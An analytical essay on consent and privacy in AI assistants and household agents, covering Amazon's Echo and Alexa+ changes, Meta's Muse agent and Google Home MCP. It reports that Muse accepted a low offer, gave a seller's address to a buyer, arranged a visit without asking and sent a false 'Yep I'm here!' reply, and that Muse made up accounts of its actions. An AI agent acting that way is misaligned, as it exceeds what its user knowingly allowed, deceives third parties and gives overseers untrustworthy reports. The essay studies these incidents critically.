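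An Echo normally waits for a wake word such as "Alexa" and then sends a recording of the request to Amazon's servers. A few models used to offer an option called "Do Not Send Voice Recordings", which had the speaker itself turn speech into text. In an interview before the option's launch, Amazon presented it as "offering more choice" and said engineers had shrunk speech-recognition models of many gigabytes to fit on one device. Although the option kept voice recordings at home, the speaker still sent Amazon a text transcript of the request, according to TWiT's *Amazon Quietly Ending Voice Recording Privacy Feature on Select Echo Devices*.

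Amazon ended the option on March 28, 2025, as it prepared Alexa+, a new version of the assistant built on generative AI. SecurityWeek's *Amazon Ends Little-Used Privacy Feature That Let Echo Users Opt Out* reports that the option was available only on the fourth-generation Echo Dot and two speakers with screens, the Echo Show 10 and Echo Show 15. It worked only for American customers who had set the language to English. Amazon said less than 0.03 percent of customers used it.

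Those customers received an email about two weeks beforehand. BGR's *You Can No Longer Stop Alexa From Sending Voice Recordings To Amazon* reports that if they did nothing, Amazon switched them to "Don't save recordings". The table compares the old option with the remaining ones, which Amazon describes in *Alexa, Echo Devices, and Your Privacy*.

| Setting | Where the audio goes | What Amazon keeps |
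|---|---|---|
| "Do Not Send Voice Recordings" (withdrawn) | Stays on the speaker, which deletes it after processing | No audio, though it receives a transcript |
| "Don't save recordings" | To Amazon, which deletes it after processing | Transcripts, for 30 days after the last request in a conversation |
| Automatic deletion | To Amazon | Recordings and transcripts, for 3 or 18 months |

Customers can also delete transcripts sooner or press a button that cuts power to the microphones, but they can't talk to Alexa while the microphones are off.

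Choosing "Don't save recordings" disables voice ID, the feature that recognizes who is speaking. Amazon's *Alexa and Alexa Device FAQs* explain that a parent can create a voice ID for a child, so that a shared speaker applies parental controls when it recognizes the child's voice. A parent who declines to have recordings saved loses this option. She can still put the whole speaker into children's mode, but that also restricts the adults who use it.

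### Agreeing to a product and agreeing to a change

Jackson (2025) wrote in *Do You Hear What I Hear?* that Amazon warned users by email that they "must now consent" to cloud processing. The phrase is odd because consent requires the ability to refuse, and these customers could refuse only by giving up spoken requests on a device they had already paid for.

A buyer who refuses the terms in a shop only goes without the product. After installation, she has spent the money, her lights and morning alarm may depend on the speaker, and the maker can treat her continued use as agreement. Suppose she paid $100 for a speaker that was worth $150 to her, partly because her voice recordings stayed at home. After the maker changes that setting, the speaker is worth $60 to her, and she could sell it for $20. She keeps it, although she would not have paid $100 for it with the new setting.

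More generally, let *p* be the price, *v* the value of the changed product to her, and *r* what she would gain by giving it up, which is the resale price less the trouble of replacing it. She would buy the changed product only if *v* were greater than *p*. Once she owns it, she keeps it whenever *v* is greater than *r*, which is usually far below *p* and may be negative if she would have to set up a dozen devices again. Whenever *v* is between *r* and *p*, she keeps using a product she would have refused to buy, and her continued use looks like acceptance.

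Amazon's disclosure was fairly good. The email told people what would change and when, and anyone who had found the old option probably understood the difference. The weak element was voluntariness, which better wording could not have fixed. The affected customers had also already refused by switching the option on, yet Amazon treated their silence as agreement. In Amazon's favour, it moved them to the remaining setting that keeps the least audio, rather than one that saved their recordings.

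A maker can't reasonably ask permission for every update, because nobody wants to approve each security fix and a delay could leave the speaker open to attack. It makes more sense to require new consent when a change goes beyond what the owner originally allowed, for instance by sending data to a new place or giving the device new powers. Other changes can annoy owners without raising this problem. In October 2026, *Amazon is taking away this Alexa feature from Echo speakers* (Keverenge, 2026) reported that Amazon had removed voice commands for the audio input socket on several older models. The socket still works and owners can control it from the app, so the change is inconvenient but gives Amazon no new access to their homes.

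### Whether the assistant needed the recordings

Amazon's main argument was that its new AI features rely on the processing power of its servers. It also said it wanted to focus on the privacy controls that customers used most and that worked well with those features. Tom's Guide's *Amazon is removing this privacy feature from its Echo smart speakers* supports the first point, noting that Apple and Google can run AI on recent phones because the phones have much more powerful chips than a typical Echo Dot and cost hundreds of dollars more.

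This explains why the language model has to run in the cloud, but it doesn't fully explain why the audio has to go there. The old option already turned speech into text on the speaker, and Alexa+ accepts typed requests, so in principle a speaker could have kept sending text to the new assistant. The result might have been worse, since a small speech-recognition model probably mishears more often, and Amazon would have had to maintain a separate system for very few people. These are reasonable concerns about quality and cost, but some customers might have accepted lower quality to keep their recordings at home.

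Some Echo devices can handle a few requests, such as turning lights on or off, when the internet connection fails, but they send Amazon the recordings once the connection returns.

The technical argument is weakest for people who didn't want the new assistant. KIRO 7 quotes an owner who wrote, "I have zero interest in the enhanced Alexa". That owner lost the old option to make way for features they had no use for.

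### What 0.03 percent can show

Amazon's usage figure may understate how many customers minded sending recordings, because a customer could opt out only if she owned one of three devices, lived in the United States, had set the device to English and knew the option existed. The Chinese state broadcaster CGTN (2025) reports critics' complaint that Amazon had buried the option in menus and done little to publicize it. The instructions in Tom's Guide support the complaint about menus, since the customer had to open the Alexa app, go to the device settings, pick a device and then find the option, and repeat this for each device.

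Usage depends on how many customers had an eligible device and knew about the option, as well as on how many wanted it. If 10 percent of customers had an eligible device, 2 percent of those knew about the option and 15 percent of those wanted it enough to switch it on, usage would be 0.03 percent. These inputs are invented, but they show that the figure is compatible with fairly widespread interest. If Amazon counted only eligible customers and most of them knew about the option, the same figure would mean that almost none of them wanted it enough to switch it on.

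Amazon could have learned more by showing eligible customers the two options side by side, with neither preselected. In the experiments on defaults, few people changed a preset even when they could see it, and far fewer will change one they have never seen. In the interview before the launch, an Amazon executive said the company believed customers should have privacy "without having to take an extra step", but this option required several steps.

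If only 300 people in a million use a feature, maintaining it may cost a lot per user, and a company may reasonably withdraw it. That cost would have been a better justification than implying that nobody cared, and it would have raised the question of whether to offer those few customers a refund.

### The move to Alexa+

In early 2026, Amazon began upgrading Prime members to Alexa+ automatically. Amazon told them that the upgrade "won't require any action from you", and they could not opt out beforehand, according to TechRadar's *Amazon is pushing Alexa+ upgrades on Prime members*. They could switch back afterwards by saying "Alexa, exit Alexa+".

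That command didn't always work. TechRepublic's *Amazon Starts Auto-Upgrading Prime Members to Alexa+ Without Warning* describes Reddit users who tried it several times without success, and a handful who said the assistant responded by explaining or defending the upgrade's benefits. Complaints on Reddit can't show how common such failures were. But even an occasional failure is worse than a hidden button, because the software a customer is trying to leave must also recognize and carry out her refusal.

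Leaving Alexa+ also doesn't restore everything. Joining it turns on Follow Up Mode, in which an Echo keeps listening for another request without the wake word. Amazon acknowledges that the speaker may mistake a remark to someone else in the room for a request and record it. Amazon's *Cancel Your Alexa+ Subscription* says that when a customer leaves, the device returns to the original Alexa with Follow Up Mode turned on. She can turn it off by voice, but only if she knows it is on. Someone who never chose Alexa+ and left on the first day could therefore end up with a speaker that listens more than it did before.

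One of Chandra and Navneet's ethical principles is that people should choose which decisions to hand over to a machine and be able to take them back. Amazon's upgrade hardly gives people that choice, though it lets them go back reasonably well when the command works. Going back was still possible in November 2026, when a German owner of several Echo devices switched Alexa+ off after a week, as described in mobiFlip's *Ich habe Alexa+ getestet und nach einer Woche entnervt wieder abgeschaltet* (2026). The old Alexa had often annoyed the owner too, with its limited understanding, but it had reliably handled lights, timers and the shopping list.

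Many members may have welcomed a more capable assistant at no extra charge, and if Amazon had only invited them to upgrade, some would have gone without it for years. Amazon could have served both these members and those who didn't want the upgrade by announcing it with an equally prominent button to decline. American law probably didn't require even that, because the consent rule the FTC used against Amazon over Prime concerns charges, and this upgrade was free.

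### What Alexa+ can do

By October 2026, Alexa+ was free to all Prime members on Echo devices, tablets, the app and the web, according to *Amazon Prime comes with an Alexa upgrade you should know about* (Hively, 2026). It had also become an agent that Amazon says can order takeaway food, reserve restaurant tables, book rides and schedule home repairs. *Alexa+ just quietly became way more useful* (Mehrotra, 2026) reports that in July Amazon added voice checkout for bookings through Amazon Wallet, along with tools that let smart-home brands connect more of their devices' features. By October, people could also use Alexa+ to book a holiday through the travel company eDreams ODIGEO, according to *Your Echo smart speaker can now book your holiday* (Wilmot, 2026).

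Amazon's FAQs show that some of the assistant's powers start switched on and others wait for the customer.

| Power | Where it starts |
|---|---|
| Buying from Amazon by voice | On, though the customer can require a spoken code or turn it off |
| Acting on "hunches", such as turning off lights when people are away | Some automatic actions are on |
| Passing details of earlier conversations to an outside service | Possible whenever the customer uses that service through Alexa+ |
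| Drafting and sending email | Off until the customer links an account |
| Paying an outside service with a card stored at Amazon | Needs permission to share the payment details |

The upgrade alone therefore doesn't give Alexa access to anyone's email, which is an important safeguard. But when someone links an email account, Alexa can send messages, and Amazon also stores content from the emails, such as contacts and upcoming events, and uses it to improve its services.

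The third row is the hardest to anticipate. In Amazon's own example, a customer asks a music service for a holiday playlist, and Alexa may tell the service about her earlier conversations on snorkelling gear and beach destinations. This is harmless enough, but Alexa could also pass on a remark about an illness or a divorce to a company that she thought was only choosing songs.

Mistaken purchases can also be harder to reverse outside Amazon's shop. Amazon refunds accidental purchases of digital content if the customer asks within seven days, but its return policies don't cover physical goods or services bought through another company's Alexa app. If Alexa booked a holiday in Benidorm for the wrong week, the customer would probably depend on the travel company's terms.

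### When parents asked for deletion

With the local option gone, customers who want to limit what Amazon holds have to rely on its deletion settings. In a case the American government brought in 2023, the FTC alleged that Amazon kept children's recordings indefinitely unless a parent asked it to delete them, and that even then it failed to remove the transcripts from all its databases. More than 800,000 children had their own Alexa profiles, according to EPIC, a privacy group. The FTC also alleged that Amazon kept some users' location data after promising that they could delete it, and used data it should have deleted to improve Alexa.

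American law requires online services for children under 13 to obtain a parent's consent, delete data on request and keep it no longer than reasonably necessary. According to ZDNET, Amazon said it kept the recordings because children speak differently from adults and the recordings helped Alexa understand them. This benefits children who use Alexa, but it doesn't justify keeping data that a parent has asked Amazon to delete.

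Amazon settled, so no court decided whether the allegations were true. It paid a $25 million penalty, about $31 for each of those profiles. The Justice Department's *Amazon Agrees to Injunctive Relief and $25 Million Civil Penalty* summarizes the court order, which requires Amazon to delete data when a user or parent asks and forbids it to misrepresent its deletion practices. Amazon must also delete any child's profile unused for 18 months, unless a parent asks to keep it. This changes what happens when a parent does nothing, since Amazon previously kept the recordings indefinitely and must now eventually delete them once the child stops using Alexa.

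The order also bars Amazon from using data to create or improve products after a customer has asked Amazon to delete it. This ban may not cover systems already trained on that data. Amazon still warns customers on its privacy page that it may keep using such systems after deleting the data.

The case weakens Amazon's argument that deletion settings adequately replaced the local option. A parent who pressed "delete" could not see whether a transcript survived in another database, and the alleged failures came out only through a government investigation. An outside researcher could more easily have checked whether a speaker was sending audio at all, by measuring how much data left the house after each request.

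## Meta's Muse, standing permission and repeated prompts

Unlike the Echo settings that Amazon changed, the permission that caused trouble for Matt Robb in September 2026 stayed as he had left it. Robb, who reviews consumer technology in Toronto, had let Muse, a new AI agent from Meta, answer messages about a keyboard he was selling on Facebook Marketplace. Muse accepted a low offer, gave the buyer Robb's address, and later told the buyer, who was waiting outside, that Robb was there. Robb was out and didn't know anyone was coming.

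### What Muse was supposed to ask about

Meta launched Muse on 8 September. It runs on a computer in Meta's cloud, so it can keep working after the user closes the app. According to Paul, Meta designed it to use several kinds of apps, including email, calendars, payments, shopping and the smart home. Someone who connects all of these has a household agent. Winnipeg Free Press' *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy* (2026) quotes Meta's launch post as saying that Muse could fill out forms for users and "negotiate on their behalf".

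When Muse proposes an action, a separate system called Sentinel allows it, blocks it or sends it to the user for approval, according to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026). Users can permit reading without permitting writing, and can limit a permission to one task, service, transaction or period of time. PPC Land adds that Muse asks before it sends an email or spends money.

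Meta's executives told Axios that asking about every small action could cause approval fatigue. Muse therefore asks before taking more sensitive actions and goes ahead with lower-risk ones that the user has already authorized. This design is sensible in principle, but how well it works depends on which actions Meta treats as sensitive and what users think they have authorized.

Marketplace sellers had some experience with automated replies before Muse. In March, Meta (2026) announced that its AI could respond to buyers' inquiries. A seller who knew that feature might reasonably have seen automatic replies as a way to avoid repeatedly typing "yes, still available".

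### The evening of the pickup

Robb said he "went into it like a guinea pig" when he spoke to Sataua for *An AI agent sent a stranger to a man's house* (2026). He entered his building's address as the pickup location and asked Muse to handle inquiries. When Muse asked for permission to send Marketplace messages, he chose "Allow Always", according to EconoTimes' *Meta's Muse Arranged a Pickup After Seller Allowed Marketplace Replies* (2026). Muse could then send replies without prompting him again.

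A buyer made a low offer for the keyboard. Muse accepted it, gave the address when the buyer asked, and arranged a pickup. Constantin (2026), in *Meta's Muse shared a user's address with a Marketplace buyer, he says*, describes a screenshot in which Muse later summarized the rest of the evening for Robb:

- The buyer reached the building at around 9:15 pm and sent several messages.
- At 9:27 an automatic reply from Robb's account read "Yep I'm here!"
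- The buyer left at 9:38 and gave Robb a negative rating.

Muse also reported that it had sent the buyer an apology from Robb's account, apparently with an offer to try again another day. Sending it was another use of the same permission. Robb then told Muse never to agree to a pickup again without checking with him.

The exact times come from Muse's own summary, and language models sometimes make up accounts of what they did. The evidence for the main events is stronger, because the Guardian reviewed messages from the exchange and reported a wait of about 20 minutes, which fits the times in the summary.

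### What Robb and Meta disagree about

David Singleton, an executive at Meta Superintelligence Labs, replied to Robb publicly before Meta had finished investigating. He wrote that Meta had looked into similar reports and consistently found that Muse "was following direct instructions and correctly asked for permission". Robb answered that Muse hadn't asked him about the sale until the buyer had arrived. *This Meta Muse incident is a scary warning about trusting AI agents* (Sood, 2026) pointed out that Singleton's statement didn't establish what had happened in Robb's case, and that Robb's screenshots didn't prove Muse had exceeded its permissions.

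By October the two accounts agreed more closely. Robb reviewed the activity with Meta and, EconoTimes reports, learned that his permission covered a reply template containing the address. Singleton said Meta's review had found "no breach of privacy controls". By then Robb was objecting to what the permission allowed. He had expected Muse to ask again before it accepted an offer or arranged a visit, and he saw answering inquiries as separate from inviting a buyer to his building.

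Both men could therefore be right, since Sentinel may have worked as Meta designed it and Robb may still never have knowingly agreed to a visit. How clearly the prompt explained the permission remains uncertain. If it mentioned addresses and pickups, Robb missed a fair warning, but if it mentioned only messages, hardly anyone would have guessed that the permission covered them. Robb says Meta intends to make the prompt clearer, which suggests that the company thought it could be improved.

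Singleton's remark about earlier cases is also less reassuring than he probably intended. If several people complained about something Muse did, and Meta found each time that they had permitted it, then they were surprised by what they had permitted. They may have been careless, but unclear prompts would likely lead to the same complaints.

### What permission to reply includes

In *Meta's Muse sent a Facebook Marketplace buyer to a seller's home*, Arntz (2026) describes the general risk that an agent will treat permission to reply automatically as permission to share sensitive information or commit someone to a meeting. Robb's permission covered a channel, Marketplace messages, which can contain almost anything. How far that permission extended seems to differ for each of Muse's actions.

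| What Muse did | Reason to think the permission covered it | Reason to think it didn't |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted a low price | Meta advertised that Muse could negotiate | Robb expected to approve any offer |
| Gave out the address | Robb had entered it as the pickup location | He expected to decide whether a buyer came |
| Arranged a visit | A pickup location implies that somebody will pick something up | Somebody has to be home, and Robb says Muse didn't ask him |
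| Wrote "Yep I'm here!" | It answered a buyer's message | It was false |

Meta's case may be strongest on the address, which news reports concentrated on. Sellers enter a pickup location so that buyers can find it, and a friend selling the keyboard for Robb would probably have given a serious buyer the address too. But the friend would also have told Robb that someone was coming at nine and asked whether he'd be in. Arranging the visit without Robb's knowledge is harder to defend, because the plan depended on where he would be that evening.

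Even a perfectly worded permission screen couldn't have prevented the false reply, because an agent clearly authorized to answer buyers can still give them wrong answers. To fix that, Meta would have to make Muse more reliable or have it check with Robb before saying where he is.

Meta's controls let users narrow a permission by service, task, transaction and time. Robb wanted help for a day, so "Always" lasted much longer than he needed. Even if he had limited the permission to one listing and one evening, the buyer could still have turned up at 9:15. He needed limits on what the messages could disclose or promise, such as a lowest price and a rule that Muse must ask him before anyone visits.

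Software can enforce some of those limits more easily than others. It can compare an offer with a minimum price and search an outgoing message for a street address, but an invitation is harder to recognize. "Come round whenever, same place as last time" contains no address, price or time, yet it commits the seller to a visit.

Meta's list of sensitive actions also seems to be based more on which tool Muse uses than on the effect on the user. Muse normally asks before sending an email, so it might well have asked before emailing Robb's address to a stranger, but it didn't need to ask before sending the address through Marketplace. A check on spending likewise wouldn't be triggered when a seller loses money by accepting too little.

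Meta can reasonably defend letting Muse send routine replies without asking. Robb chose an option with "Always" in its name, for an agent that Meta advertised as a negotiator, because he wanted to avoid the bargaining. If he had to approve every reply, Muse would save him little work. But Muse could still have asked him one question before the first visit, which would have taken him a few seconds.

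By Beauchamp and Faden's standard, Robb probably gave informed consent to automatic replies, because he seems to have understood that Muse would send them. He didn't understand that the same choice allowed visits, so Meta had his authorization for the visit but not his informed consent. Robb reviews technology for a living, so most users probably know less about such products than he does.

One incident can't show how common such misunderstandings are. People downloaded Muse about 3 million times in its first week, and many of them may have sold things without trouble. But a misunderstanding that ends well rarely makes the news. If Robb had been home, he might have been mildly surprised, sold the keyboard and never found out how broad his permission was.

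### Access that users don't remember granting

Reuters' *As Meta bets big on Muse AI agent, early safety mishaps surface* (2026), which draws on internal company posts, describes a Meta employee whom Muse reminded to answer her sister's message on Signal, an encrypted messaging service. Unlike Robb, who remembered choosing a setting, she wrote that she "definitely did not grant it access to other apps". A colleague then discovered that Muse had permission to access notifications by default on Android phones.

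This case is closer to pure default acceptance. Signal encrypts a message on its way between two phones, but once a notification displays it, any app with access to notifications may be able to read it. The employee's sister had no reason to expect that an AI agent would see what she wrote. At least two Meta employees didn't know about this default, even though Meta's staff are presumably better informed about Muse than its other users.

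Other posts describe messages that may have been meant for someone else. An employee who used Muse to check the weather for fishing received two bank balances, although he had never discussed banking with it. He feared they belonged to another user. If they did, neither user had agreed to the disclosure, however broadly their permissions were interpreted. Muse might also have invented the figures, since employees also reported that it made up information about purchases.

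Disputes like these are hard to settle afterwards. In September, the Inc. columnist Jason Aten wrote that Muse had read his private messages on a Mac without permission, and Meta denied it. Reece (2026), who develops Mac software, describes testing the claim in *Muse privacy and trust*. He made his own app try to open the database where Apple's Messages app keeps conversations, and the operating system blocked it. He then tried to reach the database through another program that might already have access, but this triggered a prompt that he thinks Aten would have noticed.

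Reece concluded that Muse probably couldn't have read the database unless Aten had allowed it. He tested only two routes, so he couldn't rule out every other explanation. He also noted that Muse had made up its first explanation, that it had read Aten's notifications. An agent's own account is therefore poor evidence of what it had access to. A block in the operating system is better evidence, because an outsider can test it without relying on Meta or Muse.

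### Asking every time

If Muse had asked Robb to approve each message that evening, he would probably have stopped the visit, at least if he had read the messages carefully. He would have seen the low price, then the address, then a proposed time, and any of the three could have alerted him.

People may stop reading permission prompts when they see them repeatedly. *Claude Code auto mode* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that users of Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for writing software, approve 93 percent of permission prompts. The approval rate alone can't establish that they approve without looking.

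Let *h* be the share of requests that a user ought to refuse, *m* the share of those that she approves by mistake, and *f* the share of acceptable requests that she refuses. Then:

approval rate = (1 − *h*)(1 − *f*) + *hm*

A 93 percent approval rate can result from either perfect or poor judgment. If 7 percent of requests deserve refusal and the user judges every request correctly, she approves 93 percent. If only 1 percent deserve refusal, and she approves all of those while refusing about 7 percent of the acceptable ones, she still approves about 93 percent but has caught no harmful requests. A high rate may also simply mean that the agent usually asks for sensible things, as a programmer who has just asked it to fix a bug should expect.

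To tell these cases apart, a company would need requests whose right answer it already knew. It could tell users that it runs occasional tests, then mix in a few clearly inappropriate requests that the software would never carry out, and count how many users refuse them. This would measure *m*, which matters most for safety. Repeating the test after a month, when the prompts are no longer new, would also be useful.

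Research on older kinds of warnings gives good reason to expect *m* to rise with repetition. *Tuning Out Security Warnings* (Anthony Vance and colleagues, 2018) reports a three-week field experiment in which people saw permission warnings as they installed apps on their phones. By the end, people heeded the warnings much less. Their attention held up better when the warnings kept changing in appearance, so learning that the apps were safe doesn't fully explain the decline.

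Even so, people heed some warnings. In *Alice in Warningland*, Akhawe and Felt (2013) analysed more than 25 million browser warnings. Users continued past about a tenth of Firefox's warnings about malware and phishing, and a quarter of Chrome's. But they continued past 70 percent of Chrome's warnings about a site's security certificate, probably in part because those warnings are often false alarms. This suggests that a household agent should prompt people only about requests they fairly often have reason to refuse.

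A rough calculation with invented numbers illustrates the tradeoff in asking less often. Suppose someone who gets 50 prompts a day skims them and catches 20 percent of the harmful actions, while someone who gets three a day reads them properly and catches 90 percent of the harmful actions those prompts cover. If *s* is the share of harmful actions that the three prompts cover, asking less often is safer when 0.9*s* is greater than 0.2, or when *s* is above about 22 percent. An agent can therefore protect its user better with far fewer prompts, provided its designers predict reasonably well which actions could do harm. In Robb's case, no prompt covered the visit, so *s* was zero.

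Prompts can also lead people to give the kind of standing permission that took Robb by surprise, because an "Allow Always" button offers a way to stop the interruptions. If a user has a 5 percent chance of pressing it out of impatience at each prompt, the chance that they will have pressed it by the twentieth is 64 percent, by the same calculation as for repeated requests for camera access. Once they press it, the agent has standing permission and stops prompting them. Leaving the button off prompts about addresses and visits would avoid this, but it would annoy some people who do want to give permission permanently.

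A prompt also has to include enough information for someone to judge the proposed action. Jenkins and colleagues argue that a person nominally "in the loop" can provide oversight only if they have the power to intervene, enough information to understand the situation, the authority to act, and a procedure to follow when something goes wrong. An approval prompt gives the account holder power and authority, but often little information. "Send this reply: Yep I'm here!" looks harmless to someone who doesn't know that a stranger is standing outside. With a better prompt, the account holder would learn that a buyer had arrived to collect the keyboard and that the reply would tell him Robb was home.

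Jenkins and colleagues also note that a supervisor may see only an agent's final output, even when the important step came earlier. By the time the buyer was at the door, Robb could have stopped the false reply but not the disclosure of his address. Asking him would have been useful when the buyer proposed to come. An agent that asks at that point also needs a sensible fallback if nobody answers, such as telling the buyer that the seller hasn't confirmed yet.

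### What withdrawing permission leaves behind

After the incident, Robb could tell Muse to stop arranging pickups and revoke its access to Marketplace, but neither step would remove his address from the buyer's phone. Sataua reports that the two of them made amends, and Robb lives in a building with security, so the lasting harm seems small. The same disclosure could put someone hiding from a violent former partner in serious danger, and they might have to move.

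Withdrawing permission has limits even when an agent has shared no data. Ebrahim Bagheri, a professor at the University of Toronto, told Sataua that an agent with access to a credit card can read all the card's past transactions within seconds, with "no taking back" what it has already seen. The user can cut off later access but may not know how the developer stores the earlier data.

Much of the exposure can therefore happen at the start. If an account holder has 20,000 old messages and receives 30 new ones a day, an agent that reads the whole mailbox as soon as she connects it will have read 20,210 messages after a week and 30,950 after a year. Withdrawing permission after a week instead of a year would protect only about a third of those 30,950 messages. A permission limited to new messages would expose only 210 in the first week, so a narrow grant at the start can protect her more than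 a quick withdrawal.

What happens to the data afterwards depends on where it has gone.

| Where the information is | What revoking the agent's access does | What else the account holder could try |
|---|---|---|
| The original mailbox or account | Stops the agent reading more | Nothing further needed, if the block works |
| The agent's memory or the company's servers | May leave existing copies in place | Ask the company to delete them |
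| Data the company has already used to train a model | Doesn't undo the training | Opt out of future training |
| A message to a buyer, friend or shop | Leaves the message with the recipient | Ask the recipient to delete it |

The problem in the second row also affects other agents. OpenAI has always-on agents, called dots, and lets users turn off memory sharing between dots and ChatGPT. According to Sataua, turning off sharing doesn't automatically delete information the agent has already received, although users can request deletion. Many people would probably assume that it did.

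The default setting matters a good deal for the third row. Axios reports that Meta may use the queries Muse users make to its models by default, but users can turn this off. Someone who turns it off after three months can protect her later queries, but Meta may already have used the earlier ones for training. Meta is also working on a confidential version that would prevent it from seeing what happens in the user's virtual workspace. That would reduce the data Meta holds, but Muse could still send a buyer an address.

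Before the account holder can clean up after an agent, she has to know what it disclosed and to whom. A detailed log would help, but Jenkins and colleagues point out that the records needed to trace an agent's errors can themselves become a form of surveillance. A complete log of Muse's activity might contain every message it had read, including the sister's message from Signal. Jenkins and colleagues suggest keeping routine data and evidence of errors under different rules. For a household agent, a short entry recording that the agent gave the home address to a particular buyer at a particular time would often be enough, without a copy of the whole conversation.

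## Google Home and permission given for a whole household

The permission Matt Robb gave Muse mostly exposed Robb himself. When an account holder connects an agent to her home's cameras and sensors, the agent can also observe her partner, her son and anyone who visits, although only she has agreed. Google began offering such connections to some American customers on 16 September 2026, when it opened early access to Home MCP.

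### What a connected agent can read and do

Home MCP lets outside agents reach a Google Home through the Model Context Protocol. Li (2026), in *Google Home MCP lets Antigravity, Claude control your smart home*, lists Google's own Antigravity, Anthropic's Claude, Hermes and OpenClaw. Any other agent that can call the protocol's tools may also connect. Early access covers English-speaking subscribers in the United States who pay $20 a month for the Advanced plan of Google Home Premium, according to Constantin (2026), in *Google Home opens to Claude, OpenClaw and other AI agents*. Europe isn't included yet.

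A connected agent can access every device in the home, from doorbells to light bulbs, and each device's event history. It can summarize footage from several cameras and look up past device states, for example to count a week's loads of laundry or work out how long the lights stayed on. It can also operate devices, speak through a Google Home speaker when it finishes a long task, and build a dashboard to replace the screens of Google's app.

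The kind of history used for something as minor as the laundry count could also show that somebody in the back bedroom was awake at three every night. A product manager at Google described the attraction as giving an agent "real-world physical context", and in a home much of that context is other people's behaviour.

Google doesn't let agents unlock doors, even if the account holder wants to allow it. This rules out one of the worst mistakes an agent could make, letting a stranger into the house. But it doesn't limit what an agent can learn, and an agent that knows when the house is empty could still tell the wrong person.

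### Setting it up

Constantin describes a setup that would put off most households:

1. The user creates a project in Google Cloud, Google's service for developers.
2. She enables the Home API, the interface through which programs reach a Google Home.
3. She configures an OAuth consent screen.
4. She obtains a client ID and a secret, which identify the agent's software to Google.
5. She enters the redirect address for her agent, to which Google sends her back after she approves the access.
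6. She publishes the app.

Under Google's general rules for developers, access granted to an app that is still in testing normally expires after seven days. Publishing the app can therefore turn a one-week permission into a standing one.

The customer prepares the consent screen here as well as reading it, whereas with most products the company prepares it. She is unlikely to get through these steps by absent-mindedly pressing "Continue", so she at least understands that she is authorizing something, which isn't true of many setup screens. But she can know how to enter a redirect address without knowing what the agent will do with three months of doorway footage.

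Google also suggests asking the agent to do the configuration as a shortcut. The agent then prepares the screen on which the user will approve the agent's own access. When Constantin wrote, Google's suggested prompt for this still pointed to a test server, so the process may well change.

The shortcut could also keep the account holder from seeing the warning in Google's setup guide that connecting an agent "can result in unexpected or even undesired behaviour", depending on the agent. The warning is honest, and probably as specific as Google can be about other companies' software. It gives the account holder a reason to be careful but doesn't help her picture a particular harm. It also addresses only her, describing an agent that controls devices "on your behalf", when several other people may have to live with the undesired behaviour.

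### Devices added later

Google already had rules for outside apps that control a home. *Manage third-party app control of smart home devices* explains that an app requests access to whole types of device. If the user presses "Allow", the app gets access to all the devices of those types that she owns and connects automatically to any she adds later. For types that Google considers sensitive, such as locks, she can also choose individual devices.

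| What she shares of a sensitive type | What happens when she adds another device of that type |
|---|---|
| All of them | The app gets access automatically |
| Some of them | She has to grant access to the new one herself |
| None of them | The app gets no access |

Suppose she has one camera, at the front door, and lets an app use it. Under the rule as Google describes it, she has shared every camera she owns, so the app can also use the one she puts in the nursery two years later. She can't share the front-door camera and exclude future ones, because she has no second camera to leave out. Her neighbour, who has two cameras and shares only one, could have to approve each later camera separately if cameras count as sensitive. The neighbour has more control only because she owned a second camera at the start.

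The rule makes sense for light bulbs, because a new bulb does much the same thing as the old ones and approving each one would be tedious. But the most important thing about a camera is where it points, so permission for one at the front door is weak evidence that the same person would allow one in the nursery. The rule also refers to devices connected to the home, so it presumably covers a camera that her partner installs without knowing about the app.

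Google had published this rule by July 2026, before Home MCP existed, and it isn't established whether the rule applies to Home MCP. Constantin's report that a connected agent reaches every device suggests that an agent's access may be at least as broad, but it doesn't show how Google treats a device added later. A subscriber could find out in a few minutes by connecting an agent, adding a cheap smart plug and asking the agent to list the home's devices. It would be more careful to repeat the test with a camera, since Google may handle cameras and plugs differently.

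### The people the agent observes

In one of Google's examples for Home MCP, a parent asks what the children did when they got home and gets the video clips back. Google (2026) suggested similar questions earlier in the year in the release notes for its own assistant, Gemini for Home, including "When did the nanny come home?" and "Where is my wife's car?" If a user has saved the nanny's name as Alice, the assistant can search the camera history for a face tagged "Alice". Users can also set up automations that run by themselves when, for example, children walk up to the door.

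In all these examples, one person asks about another. The nanny, the wife and the children may not know that anyone has asked, even though the answer describes their day.

Home cameras recorded household activity long before agents could interpret the footage, but someone had to look through it, and few parents had time to do that every evening. An agent can do it in seconds and produce a report every day. A nanny may have accepted a living-room camera on the understanding that the parents would check it if the baby got hurt. An agent can use the same footage to log her arrival times, breaks and phone calls. In terms of contextual integrity, this is a new flow of information even though the recording hasn't changed, and the clips may also go to the company that runs the agent.

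The parent's question is reasonable if the child is eight and has just started walking home alone, but more intrusive if he is sixteen and has brought a girlfriend back. Even then, a parent may have good reason to ask whether he is home, and the agent could answer yes or no without sending the clips.

### A survey on six parts of consent

In *More than just informed*, Chiang, Khan and colleagues (2024) studied what people in this position would need for their consent to count. They surveyed 360 Americans about "incidental users", people who encounter smart-home devices that someone else owns and controls. Most participants (88 percent) had been incidental users themselves, for example as guests, neighbours or workers.

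Each participant read three of six short stories. In one, a plumber works near a kitchen smart speaker, and in another, a guest rents a flat with a camera on the bedside table. Participants rated how acceptable the data collection was, from 1 to 7. The researchers then told them that one of six facets of consent was missing and asked them to rate it again. The table ranks the facets by how much their absence lowered ratings, from most to least.

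| Facet | What participants learned about the incidental user |
|---|---|
| Freely given | Felt pressured into being around the device |
| Informed | Didn't receive any information about the data collection |
| Enthusiastic | Wasn't enthusiastic about being around the device |
| Unburdensome | Would find it very hard to stop the data collection |
| Revertible | Couldn't delete the data |
| Specific | Couldn't specify details such as what the device would record |

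Ratings fell by 1.4 points on average when participants learned of pressure, but by only 0.4 when the person couldn't specify details. Across all facets, the average fell from 4.44 to 3.67, although 58 percent of individual ratings stayed the same.

When asked directly what mattered, participants agreed most strongly with statements about being informed, but their ratings reacted more to pressure. Chiang and colleagues suggest this is partly because participants may have already assumed that nobody had told the plumber about the speaker, so hearing it confirmed didn't change their minds. Nearly half had encountered someone else's device without being told about its data collection, while only 9 percent reported being pressured. The survey may therefore understate how much information matters. "Felt pressured" is also a more obvious complaint than "couldn't specify details", which is true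 of almost everyone near a smart device.

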